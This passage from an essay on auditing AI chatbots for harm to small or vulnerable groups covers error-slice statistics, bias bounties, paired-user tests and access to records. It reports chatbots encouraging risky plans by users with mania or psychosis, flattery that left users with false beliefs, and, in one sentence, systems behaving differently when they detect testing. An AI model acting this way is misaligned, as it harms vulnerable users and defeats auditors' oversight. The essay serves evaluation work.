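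*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests whether suggested groups are real. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions before looking at the errors. The software compares error rates on questions with and without each property, then shuffles the yes and no labels to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. A property that stands out must also show a gap of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on questions held back from the search.

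In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 102 of 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. The procedure confirmed six properties, five of them related to long chains of lookups. The error rate was 65% for questions with long chains and 7.5% for the rest. On samples from two public benchmarks, the procedure confirmed none of the 48 properties it tested.

Those negative results are weak evidence that the errors were evenly spread. When Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real 15-point gap, the procedure confirmed the gap less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit, for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. The simulated property applied to half of all questions, so a property that applied to 2% would be far harder to confirm. A standard correction for multiple tests found the same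 six properties and gave fewer false alarms, so auditors have little reason to prefer the new procedure.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method meant to use human effort more efficiently. A person labels whether each of a few errors belongs to a pattern, and the software selects the next errors to label. The experiments use classifiers of toxic text, whose errors are easier to recognize than errors in a long conversation about someone's marriage.

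### Paying outsiders to look

Members of a badly treated group may notice a problem that no auditor thought to check. Software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a similar scheme for systems that make predictions:

1. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group, together with a model that predicts better for that group.
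2. The organizer checks the claim on data that participants can't see.
3. If the group's prevalence multiplied by the improvement is large enough, the organizer pays the participant. The system then uses the new model for members of that group and the old one for everyone else.

Requiring submitters to provide a better model rules out groups that are just hard to predict, such as photographs of covered faces in a face recognition task. If a later submission makes results worse for an earlier group, the system goes back to the previous version that worked best for that group, so improving results for one group does not have to worsen them for another. If every accepted submission must lower the overall error rate by at least one percentage point, at most 100 can be accepted, and an organizer who pays in proportion to the improvement can cap the cost in advance.

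The guarantees are weak for small groups. Guaranteeing that the scheme recognizes every 50-point improvement for a 2% group would require more than a billion hidden cases by Globus-Harris and colleagues' formula, although smaller sets may work well in practice. The scheme also can't help people who are missing from the data.

Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues tested the scheme in *Diversified Ensembling* (2024) with 139 students, who predicted incomes from census data on about 486,000 people. The students' 45 teams made 6,914 submissions in just over a month, nearly half of them from one team that automated its search. The organizers accepted 20 submissions. The combined model beat every team's own model, but its error was only about 0.01% lower than the best team's. The starting model was already fairly good, so there may have been little left to improve.

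Companies have rarely run anything like a search for the worst-treated group. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for programs that pay outsiders to report AI bias and found five, all run by American organizations as short contests. The prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter ran the first in 2021, for software that cropped images, and gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, objected that this scoring discourages people from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people.

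The algorithmic scheme has the same flaw if it pays in proportion to prevalence times improvement. For the same improvement, a participant would earn 20 times as much for helping a group with 2% prevalence as for helping one with 0.1%. An organizer who wants to find concentrated harm could instead pay in proportion to the improvement within the group and set a minimum group size to discourage trivial claims.

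A chatbot's own answers to other people can show that better treatment is possible, so outsiders may not need to supply a better version of the chatbot, which few of them could do.

### Pairs of users

The matched-résumé method works for chatbots too. An auditor sends the same messages from two accounts that differ in one trait, and repeats the test often enough to rule out random variation.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a looser version of this test. A language model played 30 users, each with one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, and one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns, giving 810 conversations. A second model scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior was,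 from 1 to 10. When the researchers repeated the six aims with a psychologically healthy user, the chatbots behaved significantly better.

An average over users would have hidden much of the variation. Scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the best possible score, while the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. The chatbots' behavior also grew more concerning as conversations went on, so testing only single replies would have missed some of the problem.

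The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, so these scores don't show how often real users encounter such behavior. The instructions may also explain part of the rise over time. The scores are fairly credible, since the automated judge agreed with individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.49 versus 0.41).

Because the vulnerable and healthy users wrote different messages, the comparison can't show that a chatbot would treat two people differently if they wrote the same thing. An auditor can test for that with a strict pair, as when the simulated Mateo sent one message with two sets of background notes. But an auditor also needs conversations in which the user reacts to the chatbot. Someone with mania may respond to encouragement by proposing a bolder plan, which the chatbot then encourages too, and an auditor who fixes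 every message in advance won't see that happen.

Tests of companion chatbots found similar differences. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports the average number of "red flags" in conversations with six invented users, based on 80 trials per user across eight apps. At the planning stage of a crisis, the average ranged from 6.6 for a young woman to 18.5 for an elderly widow. The average for all six users was 12.4, about a third below the widow's. The users differed in several ways at once, so the results show who fared worst but not which trait was responsible.

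### Records the auditor needs

Pairs work only if the auditor can give the chatbot the information it would have about a real user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* criticizes audits that start every conversation with no memory. A personalized chatbot may behave differently after months with one person, so a test on a fresh account can miss what its regular users experience. The auditor needs to load a realistic history or keep test accounts running long enough to build one.

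The same paper argues that a one-off audit also misses changes in how a user sees the system's responses. Someone may at first enjoy food suggestions based on their culture and later find them stereotyped. The paper proposes letting people report harm during the conversation, and continuing to do so after release. A chatbot could try to learn what each person finds harmful, but the paper warns that this would burden marginalized users most, because they would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves.

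Such reports would help with the harms the paper covers, which users recognize and feel bad about. They would do much less for people who enjoy the harmful response, such as the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still gave high ratings. Someone else has to judge these people's conversations.

Auditors can also draw test cases from the conversations a developer used for training, so they don't have to guess which cues set off harmful behavior.

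Logs of real use show how common each group is, but an auditor who invents cases can't be sure of those proportions. Zhou and colleagues warn that this changes what their test results mean. A fault found with invented cases is real, but the affected group may be smaller than the chosen minimum. If the system passes, the result applies only to the users the auditor assumed it has.

Developers also run experiments in which only some users get a new version. A company may use the results to build a model that predicts the new version's effect on each person, then offer an auditor the average prediction for each group. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that such averages can be wrong for a group even when the model learned from a randomized experiment and its average prediction across all users is correct. The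 auditor should ask for the experiment's actual results in each group.

None of these records makes an audit conclusive, because a system can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested or encounters a cue the auditor does not know about.

### Privacy and legal access

The records most useful to an auditor are also the most sensitive. To check how a chatbot treats people with psychosis, an auditor has to know which users show signs of it, and a list of those users would be dangerous to them if it leaked. A developer could keep the conversations on its own computers, run the auditor's analysis there and release only totals. That protects most people, but a total for a very small group can still reveal something about its members. Organizations often withhold small totals for that reason, even though the auditor may need them.

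Data donation, as in the studies of YouTube and Facebook, avoids some of these problems because people choose to share their own records. It doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, but it reaches few people. A panel of 1,181 people, the size of the YouTube study's, would include on average only about one person from a group that makes up 0.1% of users, and would have a 31% chance of including none. Finding 300 such people would take about 300,000 donors. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and someone who secretly relies on a chatbot may be especially reluctant to share the conversations. Donated chats can also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

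European law now gives outsiders a stronger claim to information about at least one chatbot. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the act, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Its duties include assessing and reducing risks, paying for independent audits and giving access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

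How much this helps depends on what the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine say they apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users, and expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. A user who asks for encouragement to gamble may never trigger a web search. If the duties stop at search, auditors could get records of how ChatGPT answers factual questions but not of the conversations where flattery would be most rewarded.
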